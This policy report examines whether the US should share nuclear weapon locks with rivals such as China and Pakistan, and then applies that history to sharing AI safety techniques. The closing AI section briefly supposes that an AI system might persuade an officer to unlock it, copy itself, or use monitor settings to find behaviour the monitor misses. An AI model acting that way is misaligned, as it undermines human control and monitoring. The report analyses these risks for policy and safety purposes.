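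Nuclear rivals resemble racing drivers in that each faces an opponent who will use any advantage, so a military staff that can have its weapons ready sooner at no added risk will be tempted to do so. But a driver speeds up without thinking about it, whereas a government deploys weapons by deliberate decision, often after years of argument and for reasons unrelated to locks. There are also only nine nuclear states, far too few for the kind of statistics that at least partly settled whether safety devices lead drivers to take more risks.

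The limited history suggests that countries often make their weapons ready to use without waiting for locks. American bombs were already mounted on allied aircraft in Europe when Kennedy ordered locks for them. India announced its first submarine patrol with nuclear missiles in 2018, without American locks, and a submarine at sea cannot collect warheads from a distant store. The Soviet Union is the strongest evidence that locks encourage riskier deployment, since by the 1970s it had locks and also kept many land-based missiles ready with their warheads fitted. But it had also acquired missiles that could stay fuelled for long periods, and it faced about a thousand American Minuteman missiles that could launch within minutes. Those two facts would explain the higher readiness even if the locks had no effect.

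### How much readier is too ready

Simple arithmetic can show how much extra readiness would cancel the benefit of a lock. Let d be the number of weapon-days that an arsenal spends mated, meaning with warheads fitted to missiles or aircraft. Ten weapons mated for thirty days make 300 weapon-days, so d rises whether a state mates its weapons for longer or mates more of them. Let p be the daily chance that someone uses a mated weapon without authority, and a the daily chance that it explodes by accident. Let e be the share of p that a lock removes. The danger is then:

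d[p(1 − e) + a]

Without a lock, e is zero and the danger is d(p + a). A lock therefore reduces the danger if d grows by a factor of less than (p + a) / [p(1 − e) + a].

Suppose the lock stops nine unauthorised uses in ten, so that e = 0.9. If accidents never happen, a is zero and the factor is 10. The state could keep its weapons mated for almost ten times as long and still be safer than before. If accidents are as likely as unauthorised use, a equals p, and the factor is 2 divided by 1.1, or about 1.8. Most of the margin is lost because the lock does not prevent accidents, and every extra day of readiness adds to the risk of them.

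If a state mates fifty weapons during thirty days of crisis each year and a equals p, the lock still reduces the total danger when crisis deployments grow to 50 days, but increases it from about 55. At 90 days the danger is 65 per cent higher than it was at 30 days without the lock. If the state keeps the weapons mated all year because it has the lock, d grows about twelvefold and the danger rises even if accidents are impossible.

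The next table gives the break-even growth in d for other cases. The last column shows the break-even growth if the donor also supplies safety devices that prevent nine in ten accidents.

| Accidents compared with unauthorised use | Lock with e = 0.9 | Perfect lock | Lock with e = 0.9, plus safety devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never happen | 10 | No limit | 10 |
| A tenth as likely | 5.5 | 11 | 10 |
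| Equally likely | 1.8 | 2 | 10 |
| Ten times as likely | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |

Improving a lock does little where accidents are common. If accidents and unauthorized use are equally dangerous, even a perfect lock can offset no more than a doubling of d. Adding safety devices restores the full amount by which d can rise before it cancels the benefit. A donor that expects its lock to lead to readier weapons should therefore also supply protection against accidents, or at least train the recipient's troops in handling weapons and fighting fires.

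A lock on a warhead does not protect it from an accident with its missile. In 1980, a socket dropped during maintenance ruptured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, and the resulting explosion threw the warhead out through the concrete door of the silo. The warhead was in danger because it was sitting on a fuelled missile, and would have been untouched in a store some miles away. Collins and colleagues credit the warhead's safety features with preventing any detonation, and doubt that a poorer state's weapon would do as well. They add that the Soviet Union had nothing to fear from fallout in Arkansas, while an accident in Pakistan could kill people in India.

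The calculation leaves out several things, and they do not all change the result in the same direction. It counts every event as equally bad, but an unauthorised launch against a rival's city would probably do far more harm than an accident at a remote base, and would be more likely to start a war. If an accident is a tenth as harmful as such a launch, the break-even factor in the equal case goes back up from 1.8 to 5.5. The formula also treats stored weapons as free of danger, but thieves may take them, and a lock would delay the use of a stolen one.

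Mated weapons, however, make it easier for a leader to fire on a false warning. Locks cannot prevent this, because the leader would give the order himself and have the right code. In the formula, this danger shrinks the margin just as accidents do.

The value of e can also change, because each state chooses when to lift its controls, as the Nautilus Institute points out. If a state gives its field commanders the codes for half of the days on which the weapons are mated, the lock does nothing on those days and e falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The break-even factor then drops to about 1.8 even if there are no accidents, and to 1.3 if a equals p. A government would be most likely to release the codes in the worst days of a crisis, when p is probably highest, so the true margin could be even smaller.

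Nobody knows p or a for any country. Frketic and colleagues emphasised that the world has never had an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion. This record suggests that both numbers are small for the arsenals that produced it, but it is much weaker evidence about a new arsenal. If a state has gone twenty years without a disaster, the yearly chance could still be as high as 14 per cent, since about one state in twenty would go that long without one at that rate. American rules limit the chance of an accidental explosion, but these limits are design standards for American warheads.

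The growth in d is just as uncertain, and it matters most. Only growth caused by the lock counts against it, and outsiders do not know, for example, whether Pakistan would send its de-mated warheads to the front in a crisis even without the lock. Outsiders might see d change, because moving warheads takes convoys and guards that satellites and informants may notice. But they would see this only after the recipient had the lock, when the donor could no longer take it back.

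## Secrets on both sides and China's request for locks

A government that accepted the risk of readier weapons might still refuse to share a lock, because fitting it would require its engineers to talk to the other country's engineers, and officials on both sides would worry about revealing secrets. This objection applies to any help that involves the inside of the warhead, and it strongly influenced the American response when China asked for coded locks.

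### What each side stands to lose

The donor fears that explaining its locks will reveal how its warheads are designed, because recent American locks sit deep inside the warhead. The recipient might use what it learns to build better weapons, or to unlock an American weapon it had obtained. It might also pass the knowledge on, as A. Q. Khan did with Pakistan's centrifuge technology.

Asking for locks suggests to a rival that the recipient's weapons have none, or poor ones. If the work goes ahead, the recipient's engineers have to describe the warhead, and the donor may learn which accidents would set it off and how crews receive their codes. The recipient also fears sabotage in a finished lock from abroad, such as the "kill switch" that Pakistanis suspected.

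The recipient usually has fewer ways to protect its secrets. A donor can offer an old model or leave out the most sensitive parts, but the recipient needs a lock that fits the warhead it actually has. A state with a small arsenal also loses more if a rival discovers a fault that all its weapons share.

### Why drawings are not enough

A recipient given a full set of drawings would not have to describe its warheads, but the drawings alone would probably not give it a working lock. Building complicated things depends partly on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, know-how that people cannot fully write down and that others learn by working beside them.

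The sociologist Harry Collins found a clear example in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. Scientists had published descriptions of it, but the only laboratories in his study that succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. American weapons plants had a similar experience in the 2000s, when they tried to resume making a warhead material known as Fogbank. They had records of the old process, but the new batches fell short until staff realised that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential. The people who first made the material had not known this, so they could not have written it down.

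An engineer building a lock needs to know how to test it, which faults matter and how much rough handling it must survive while still opening for a valid code. Someone who has seen locks fail can explain an odd test result to a colleague in a few minutes. Without such help, the recipient may build a lock that sometimes fails to open for the right code, and officers who fear being unable to fire will not accept it.

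The donor's security officials can check a document line by line before it leaves the country, but a document alone may not be enough. Conversation works better, but officials have much less control over what an engineer says when a foreign colleague asks a good question.

### What China asked for

Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) gives the fullest account by a participant of how American and Chinese weapons scientists met. Hecker promoted the cooperation as director of Los Alamos, so he is partly judging his own work when he calls it the right policy. But he is open about what the Americans gained from the visits, including things the Chinese might prefer he had left out.

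The contacts began with Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who visited Los Alamos in 1978 with a delegation of Chinese scientists. Few people knew he had close ties to China's weapons programme. He invited Harold Agnew, who had been director of Los Alamos until 1979, and in 1982 arranged for him to see the Lop Nur nuclear test site. Agnew was the first Westerner to go there, and he travelled as a private citizen.

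Agnew walked through the test tunnels and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. Knowing the rock's properties helps scientists estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors. His hosts asked many questions about the American weapons programme, and he said he told them very little. They also asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew took the request to Washington, where the Department of Energy refused it, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow such help.

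The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a poor reason to refuse China's request. China had exploded its first device in 1964, before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it counted as a nuclear-weapon state even though it joined the treaty only in 1992. The American law on Restricted Data would have been a much better reason, at least for refusing a modern lock.

In June 1990 Yang arranged for five Americans to visit Lop Nur and several other weapons sites. John Hopkins, who led the Los Alamos weapons programme, went with his wife Adele, a chemist at the laboratory. The other three worked on foreign intelligence. The Chinese knew this and evidently accepted being studied in return for the contact.

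Chinese experts repeatedly asked for coded locks in the following years, according to *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding's study of American help to rivals. Washington neither agreed nor clearly refused. The two sides also misunderstood each other's terms. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so a Chinese scientist who wanted to improve a warhead's *anquan* might have meant a fire-resistant explosive, a coded lock or a better-guarded storage site. An American official would have treated these as different requests and sent them to different offices. American and Russian engineers had planned a shared glossary at their first meeting on warhead safety in 1993, whereas American and Chinese specialists published a joint glossary of nuclear security terms only in 2008.

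### What the laboratories learned, and what Washington allowed

In February 1994 the head of the Chinese military's nuclear weapons work, General Qian Shaojun, toured the three American weapons laboratories with Hu Side of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The visitors asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused. Hecker went to China in March and wrote a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, in May.

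Los Alamos had concluded from its contacts that China built its weapons mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. Chinese warheads seemed not to use insensitive high explosive or to meet the American one-point safety standard, which covers a detonation that starts at a single point. These apparent weaknesses were the best argument for helping China. Recipients of such help fear exposing weaknesses like these, but Chinese scientists had revealed them before receiving any.

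The same paper suggested that Russia might already have helped China with locks, but the evidence is thin. Hecker and his colleagues have since searched Russian publications and found signs of steady cooperation between the two countries' weapons institutes from 1992 onwards. That cooperation seems to have focused on weapons science and included little work on safety and security.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's headquarters in Mianyang, in Sichuan province. The Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban, to make their weapons safer. That same week they carried out a test at Lop Nur without telling their guests. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whom Hecker cites, reports that the test was meant to prove the principles of a lighter, more advanced warhead. China says it demonstrated insensitive explosive in its last test, in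 July 1996. The tests could have served both purposes, and an American who helped with safety would have found it hard to know whether he was assisting that work or the development of new warheads.

It is uncertain how much China wanted locks by then. After the October visit, the hosts wrote down eight subjects for cooperation, including lasers, shock waves, computing and the protection of nuclear material, but not locks or warhead safety. Hecker nonetheless recommended warhead safety to Curtis because his hosts had expressed particular interest in it. They may have been willing to express that interest only in conversation, or Hecker may have overestimated it because he hoped to find it.

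The State Department limited the new programme to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material. Six American agencies supervised it, and most officials in Washington worried about spying and about possible Chinese links with the nuclear and missile programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. American and Chinese specialists held workshops from 1996, started joint projects in 1997, and spent a week in Beijing in June 1998 demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. Los Alamos hoped this work would build enough trust to discuss warhead safety later. But the Chinese had brought in their civilian institutes to match the wider American team, and the weapons scientists on the two sides saw less of each other than they had in 1994.

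### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Republican Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee widened its inquiry to spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information about the W-88, a modern warhead for American submarine missiles.

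The committee's classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. On 6 March the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

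A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence for the director of the CIA in 1999. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its programme by letting it "focus down critical paths". The panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Some critics of the Cox report seemed to dismiss the spying. Scholars at Stanford accused the Cox committee of alarming claims and factual errors, and said its report left readers unable to judge how much China had learned from spies and how much from open sources.

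The Jeremiah panel's finding matters for the secrecy objection because it means that tacit knowledge protects a donor less when the recipient is skilled enough to use even a small leak. Stolen drawings would probably have been of little use to a country without its own weapons laboratories. But China had been testing warheads for thirty years, so it could use a secret to avoid spending time on designs that would not work, much as the French used an American "no".

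But no one has shown that the safety and safeguards programme leaked anything. The informant approached the CIA in 1995, before the programme's first workshop, so his information cannot have come from it. The dates alone do not rule out the laboratory visits of the 1980s as a source, although Hecker says the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos remain unproven. The Jeremiah panel urged the government to assess the scientific contacts separately, because they might improve the safety and control of Chinese weapons.

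Neither government waited for such an assessment. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contact, and China suspended all dealings with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. The laboratories later resumed work with Chinese civilian institutes, but exchanges between the two countries' weapons scientists did not recover.

Hecker tried to revive the cooperation in 2004, when the two governments were on unusually good terms. Qian wanted a letter from Washington stating that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get officials to agree that it had been legal, but they would not sign a statement that it had been beneficial. Hu explained why Qian insisted. The Chinese public had known little about the men who built the country's bombs until the Cox report publicly accused China of theft. Many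 people, including some of the men's relatives, then believed the men had copied the bombs, and the accusation did lasting damage to the people in China who most wanted contact.

Chinese interests had also changed. Hu said that only about 100 of his academy's 20,000 staff worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects, and that they would rather cooperate on basic science. Hecker does not mention locks in his account of the 2004 discussions.

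### American and Chinese contact in 2026

The civilian work achieved a good deal before it too declined. American laboratories helped China secure radioactive sources near the venues for the 2008 Olympics, and the two governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. The civilian work may have brought some benefits to the weapons sites through Chinese colleagues, but the Americans could not check. From 2014 to 2020, Brandt and Hecker ran a Stanford programme on nuclear terrorism and related dangers, as they report in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (2023). Many of the Chinese participants came from the Beijing institute that does theoretical work on warheads, so a university could still reach people whom the American weapons laboratories could not.

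In July 2026 Hecker called military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters between the United States and China "essentially nonexistent". Their officials last held a formal arms control meeting in November 2023, and China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2026 they met quietly to discuss an American allegation that China had resumed nuclear testing.

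A possible return to laboratory visits came up that autumn. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) summarises a CNN report of 6 October that China had first raised the idea, and that the two sides had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), senior Chinese officials denied three days later that they had proposed it. CNN relied on an unnamed source, and Chinese officials had reason to avoid looking eager, so it is unclear which account is right. The talks seem to have grown out of the dispute over testing and had no stated connection with warhead safety.

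On 19 November Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps. Ten days earlier, former American officials had met Chinese experts in Beijing for a third unofficial dialogue on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country checks its own weapons systems for ways they might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, led the delegation. Participants worked on shared principles for the reviews. The method suits governments that do not trust each other, since each country examines its own weapons and need not show anyone the results. But a country gains little from a review if it lacks the know-how to correct the faults it finds.

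China has perhaps 600 warheads and is building a larger and readier force. The Americans who worried in the 1990s about helping China control its weapons could not have known that China would make those weapons readier without American locks.

### Ding's explanation

Ding offers a general explanation for why the United States helped some countries and not others. He argues that what one country must share with another depends on the device. A rival can build a simple lock from a description, even if the two governments are enemies. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, which engineers can pass on only if they already have regular contact. Earlier contact also teaches them which subjects to avoid and gives security officials some confidence in them. If a government introduces the engineers only when it wants to share a complex device, it is probably too late.

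He tested the argument on four cases, using archives and 20 interviews. The first four rows below come from his study. This report adds France and the column on political relations to help test the argument.

| Recipient | Help in question | Complexity | Contact beforehand | Outcome | Relations between governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The idea of a coded lock | Low | Little | Shared | Hostile |
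| China, 1990s | Coded locks | High | Limited | Not shared | Wary, then bad |
| Russia, from 1994 | Monitoring and protection of warheads | High | Regular since 1988 | Shared | Unusually good |
| Pakistan, from 1998 | Coded locks | High | Slight | Locks refused, guard equipment given | Uneasy partnership |
| France, from 1971 | Safety practice, later more | Rising | Slight at first | Shared in stages | Improving |

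Ding's argument explains the Chinese case well. Feaver and Niou's model, which is based on motives, had predicted that the United States would help China. Ding can accept that Washington had a motive and still explain why it didn't help.

### Politics, weakness and skill

Good relations could have produced both the contact and the sharing. The Soviet case counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since American officials publicised the lock during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. For the complex devices, however, contact varied with political relations. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's explosions in 1988 because their foreign ministers had agreed to it. In 1994 the State Department narrowed the laboratories' programme in China while Chinese weapons scientists were eager for more. Washington limited the contact for much the same reasons that it withheld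 the locks, so the lack of contact can't count as an independent cause.

Contact seems to have had some effect of its own, though. In Russia the laboratories' engineers, who had known each other longer, got further than Pentagon officials in the same years and under the same government. In China after 2003, the civilian institute that had worked with American laboratories since 1984 received substantial help, while the weapons academy received none. Both comparisons are imperfect, because the more successful partners were also working on less sensitive subjects.

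Russia's weakness after 1991, when guards went unpaid and institutes needed contracts, probably determined the scale and speed of the work. In 1994 Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China's weapons complex, but he found isolation and a lack of expertise, which worried Washington far less. The end of the Russian programme also suggests that weakness mattered. By 2005 the engineers on both sides had worked together for more than a decade, yet the exchange lapsed as Russia recovered. This does not refute Ding, who claims only that contact is necessary, but it does mean that a government cannot rely on contact alone to keep cooperation going.

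Weakness does not explain everything, since the joint measurements of 1988 came before the Soviet collapse. The partners also differed in skill. The Soviet Union carried out 715 nuclear tests, China about 46 and Pakistan a handful. Both of Ding's successes involved the Soviet, later Russian, weapons complex, which came closest to matching the American one. Its engineers needed the least help with tacit knowledge and had the most to teach in return. The four cases cannot separate the effect of skill from Ding's explanation, because the most skilled country also had the best contacts whenever the device was complex.

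His successes and failures also concern different devices. TOBOS, the project in Russia that got furthest, monitored warhead containers with equipment designed by Russian engineers. None of the four countries is known to have received a modern coded lock that works inside the warhead, and the engineers who worked together for years in Russia do not seem to have tried to share one. His theory may still be right about such locks, but it has not been tested on a case in which a donor offered one to a well-connected recipient. Britain comes closest, with decades of contact, but it reportedly showed no interest.

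### Whether Washington wanted to share with Pakistan

Ding's argument holds only if the United States wanted to share with the countries it refused. Otherwise the refusals are not evidence about the effect of contact between engineers. After September 2001, American officials were divided over sharing the locks with Pakistan, and Pakistan was reluctant to describe its warheads. Pakistan might therefore well have gone without the locks even if American and Pakistani engineers had known each other for twenty years.

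More contact might have reduced some of the mistrust. Pakistani engineers who had worked with Sandia for a decade would have been better able to judge whether a lock did only what the Americans said it did, and American lawyers might have had a record of harmless exchanges to cite. But it would not have stopped Pakistan worrying that outsiders would learn where its weapons were, and that worry limited even the simple help with fences.

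China's 1982 request is a clearer test of what happens when weapons scientists have almost no contact. The two governments were cooperating against the Soviet Union, but Agnew was almost the only American weapons scientist the Chinese had shown round their test site. Washington refused, which fits Ding's explanation, but the recorded reason was legal, and nobody got as far as asking whether American engineers could have taught their Chinese counterparts to build the device. Ding's explanation holds here only if officials who knew their Chinese counterparts would have read the treaty more generously. Yet Nixon's administration read the law generously for France, with which it had hardly any such contact.

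The order of events was different in France, which Ding did not study as a case. Nixon decided to help when American and French warhead engineers had little contact, and more contact followed. Most of the cooperation on warheads came only after the engineers and officials had been meeting for years.

The French case supports Ding on one point, because the two governments started with procedures and took up more sensitive subjects as they came to know each other. But it also shows that a president who wants contact between engineers can create it in a few years, even with a country that had spent the previous decade quarrelling with his own. France was an ally with a capable weapons establishment, and it offered to open its atomic files. China offered less when it asked for locks, but it did show Americans its test site and its main weapons institute, which was more than Washington would show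 in return.

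## Sharing AI safety techniques with rival states

The United States and China have the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and a serious accident with one country's AI could harm the other. Their governments trust each other little more than they did when China asked for coded locks. Several American policy specialists have therefore studied the history of the locks to judge whether a country can make a rival's AI safer without also making it more powerful.

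AI safety work includes testing a system for dangerous abilities before release, training it to do what its operators intend, monitoring it while it runs and guarding it against theft. Most of the systems that worry governments are large models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data. A model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and the copy fits on a hard drive, so it is easier to carry away than a warhead.

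### A "Permissive Action Link for AI"

Jason Matheny made the comparison most directly when he called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". He was in a good position to be heard. According to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*, he served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress, and was the founding director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. In 2022 he became president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government.

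Locks for AI could serve two different purposes. One is to prevent unauthorised use of AI weapons by soldiers or thieves, as a permissive action link (PAL) does for nuclear weapons. The other is to stop the AI system itself from doing something that no person has authorised, such as firing or copying itself to other computers. A capable AI system might look for ways round its lock and try to persuade an officer to open it, a problem nuclear engineers never had with warheads.

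NSCAI had the first meaning in mind when it recommended, in a January 2021 draft of its final report, paying for research on features that would keep unauthorised people from using AI-enabled weapons or reprogramming them. It added that the United States could share these methods with Russia and China "if appropriate". A footnote cited the locks as the precedent, but dated their disclosure to the 1970s, about a decade too late. The commissioners doubted that AI had an equivalent device that would reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised escalation "without simultaneously significantly increasing the military performance of that system".

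NSCAI's official summary of the final report's chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, keeps the research but mentions neither sharing nor the locks. This is weak evidence that the commissioners changed their minds, since summaries leave things out. Their doubt was sound in any case, because software that keeps an autonomous weapon from firing at the wrong target also makes it a better weapon, whereas a PAL doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

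The commissioners' other ideas for Russia and China involved sharing less technology. They proposed an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave, modelled on the 1972 agreement that set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships. They also suggested "automated escalation tripwires", which would keep a system from escalating a conflict in certain situations unless a person intervened. Each country could build these into its own weapons without seeing another's.

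Four years later RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) took the nuclear precedent more seriously. It suggested that the United States might again want to "keep its competitors safer to assure its own safety". It recommended that American and Chinese experts start meeting before their governments need them to cooperate, even if they only restate what both sides already accept. But it considered technical topics risky and preferred that the experts discuss incident reports and risk-management protocols.

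The commentary draws partly on Ding's argument that sharing complex devices requires earlier contact between engineers, but it wrongly credits such contact with the success of American and Soviet cooperation on locks. The Soviet Union learned of the lock in the early 1960s with very little earlier contact, because the idea was simple enough to print in a magazine. Contact mattered in the 1990s, when engineers in Russia worked on monitors for warhead containers. A government with a safety idea that is easy to explain therefore does not need to build a relationship before passing it on.

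### What each kind of sharing would reveal

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) names four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might improve AI's dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose national secrets outside AI. It might also let the rival carry out sabotage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software, which is similar to the "kill switch" that Pakistanis feared. The researchers judged each area by reasoning, without running experiments, and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation.

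In the nuclear cases, the danger of leaks depended mostly on how much the help involved the warhead's design. AI safety techniques can be ranked in much the same way, by how much someone must know about the model to use them.

Published ideas require the least knowledge of a particular model, and their nearest parallel is the disclosure of the lock between 1961 and 1963. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. American and British researchers published the method in 2017, so anyone in China could read about it. But it can teach a model whatever its owner likes, and RAND points out that a developer could use it to instil Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

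A published safety idea can also help a rival build better models. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings, partly to find evidence that it is safe. According to RAND, their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. These designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to developers short of advanced chips, such as Chinese companies under American export controls. McNaughton's speech on coded locks could not have improved a Soviet warhead in this way. But secrecy would keep such research from most of the people who could build on it, including Americans, because they work outside the company that made the discovery.

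Evaluation methods are more closely tied to the AI model itself. They resemble the subjects that Foster allowed in the talks with France, such as how engineers inspect weapons and think about risk. RAND points out, for example, that a developer could use a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks to train the model to carry them out. Testers also have to bring out a model's best performance, because a dangerous ability they overlook may surface after release. Bucknall and colleagues note that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. Some developers have since built this instruction into their models.

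Some tests also require secrets unrelated to AI. To judge whether a model could attack a country's power supply, for example, testers may need to know where that supply is vulnerable. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work together on less sensitive questions, such as how often a model states falsehoods and what makes a test reliable. They also mention early demonstrations of testing environments that keep the test data private, which is similar to the aim of the Moscow institute's radiation detectors.

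Incident reports, like the Russian and American workshops on nuclear accidents, mainly expose weaknesses in the sender's systems, though a careless report could also show readers how to defeat a safeguard. In an interview with AI2050, a fellowship programme that funds his research, Ding described how other industries overcome the reluctance to report. Airlines and nuclear power companies share accident data through international associations that keep it confidential, such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which was founded after the Chernobyl disaster. A badly run power station may share its figures only if no one but other operators will see them.

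Ding also found that China has a remarkable safety record in aviation and nuclear power. Chinese aviation staff were once afraid to report mistakes, and in his account the authorities responded largely by punishing people who failed to report. The American aviation regulator later held up China as a model for India. China and the United States could therefore help each other with incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report serious incidents.

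Airlines may have a stronger reason to cooperate than AI companies do. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, whereas an AI company might gain customers when a rival's system fails. An airline also learns little about building aircraft from another's accident report, but a full record of a model's misbehaviour can reveal something about how its developers trained it. A useful AI incident report would therefore describe what the system did, the harm it caused and the warning signs, but leave out how the system was trained.

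Security for model weights is the closest AI equivalent of the fences in Russia and the guard equipment in Pakistan. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for encrypting weights, for the hardware that protects them and for letting outsiders check the security without access to the weights. Countries have long agreed on public encryption standards while keeping their own systems secret. Discussing defences could reveal their weaknesses, however, which was also the Russian objection to American visits.

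Helping a rival guard its model weights has a drawback that helping Russia fence in its warheads did not. The United States had no wish to steal a Russian warhead, so any thief the fences stopped was an enemy of both countries. But American and Chinese intelligence agencies would presumably each like a copy of the other country's best models, so a government that helped its rival guard its weights would be helping to keep out its own spies. Chinese companies also let anyone download the weights of many of their leading models, so there is no point in guarding those. Cooperation makes most sense against criminals and terrorists who might steal a model that neither government wants them to have.

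Some safeguards are programs that monitor what a model does and can alert a person or stop the model, much as the devices tested in Moscow raised an alarm if someone opened a warhead container. Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperating on tests of these monitors is less risky than cooperating on tests of the models. Engineers can explain a monitor without describing the model. Still, the exact settings should stay secret, because a person, or possibly the model, can use them to look for behaviour that the monitor will miss.

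Training methods are the hardest to share, like the locks deep inside a warhead. Whether a method makes a model more honest may depend on the training data, the order of the steps and the size of the model, so an engineer who explains why it works has to explain much of how the company builds its models. Some of the know-how is also tacit, so a document might not be enough.

Kissinger's negative guidance would work here. A Chinese team could describe three ways of training a model not to deceive its operators, and an American who had tried them could say which had failed. The answer might save the Chinese team months of computing, but it could also help it avoid errors that affect the rest of the model's training.

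Verification, or checking what a rival claims about its AI, has a nuclear precedent in the joint measurements of 1988. Western and Chinese scientists recommended research on it at an unofficial meeting in Venice in 2024. For example, an inspector might confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the best subjects for cooperation, because confirming a claim that both sides already know need not teach either how to build a better model. But an inspector in a data centre could learn about its hardware and guards, and a rival could hide a flaw in the checking software that would let it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find its faults.

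| Safety work | Nearest nuclear case | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Disclosure of the coded lock, 1961–1963 | Little, though some ideas also make models more efficient |
| Evaluation methods | Safety talks with France | Ways to get more out of a model; weak points in national infrastructure |
| Incident reports | Russian and American workshops on accidents | Flaws in the sender's models; ways past safeguards |
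| Security for weights, monitoring from outside | Fences and container monitors in Russia | Gaps in the defences |
| Training methods | Locks inside the warhead; negative guidance | How the company builds its models |
| Verification | Joint measurements of 1988 | Hardware and security of data centres |

Bucknall and colleagues also recommend shared protocols, meaning written rules and good practice. These mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. By the end of 2024, 17 Chinese companies had signed a set of safety commitments, and several American developers had published frameworks for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The risk is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

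### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Nixon could order American officials to help France because governments owned the nuclear secrets. Private companies hold most of the unpublished knowledge about AI safety, and they have commercial reasons to keep it from competitors, whether Chinese or American. Congress has passed no law that makes this knowledge secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does for warhead design, so a company could publish a safety method without asking permission. An American president who wanted to share one would usually have to persuade the company first.

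AI researchers also have far wider contact with each other than weapons scientists ever had. Americans and Chinese write AI papers together more often than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign author. If Ding is right about earlier contact, these ties should help. But university researchers rarely train the most advanced models. In China's nuclear programme, too, contact lasted longest with civilian institutes, while the weapons academy that had asked about locks stopped taking part.

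A bigger problem for the analogy is that AI safety techniques can also make models more useful. Insensitive explosive makes a warhead heavier and a PAL adds a step before firing, so a military accepts some inconvenience in return for safety. RLHF helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, so developers would have wanted it even if they cared nothing about safety. A rival would gladly take such a method, which gives the donor a reason to hesitate. But a rival that wants the method for its own purposes will probably also use it, whereas a military may never install the locks it is given.

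RAND raised the familiar worry that safety encourages risk, warning that giving China the "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". A Chinese commander might trust a more reliable but still imperfect system with decisions he had previously left to officers. If a training method halves the rate of serious failures but the army then uses the system three times as much, the number of serious failures will rise by 50%.

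This objection is strongest for military systems, because doubts about reliability are one of the main reasons armies don't rely on them. It is weaker for commercial models, which companies in both countries have released before anyone had solved their safety problems. A better safety method would probably do little to speed up their spread.

### Months of lead against months of safety

The strongest reason for sharing is that many AI accidents would cross borders. RAND lists the spread of dangerous biotechnology, a crisis started by a malfunctioning autonomous weapon, and large accidents involving AI that runs important parts of the economy. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a technique that reliably stops a system from copying and improving itself without human approval. They think a state could share it if doing so would "reduce overall global risk" and expose no sensitive information.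 Such a technique would have a purpose close to that of a PAL, and American and Chinese leaders would have the same interest in it.

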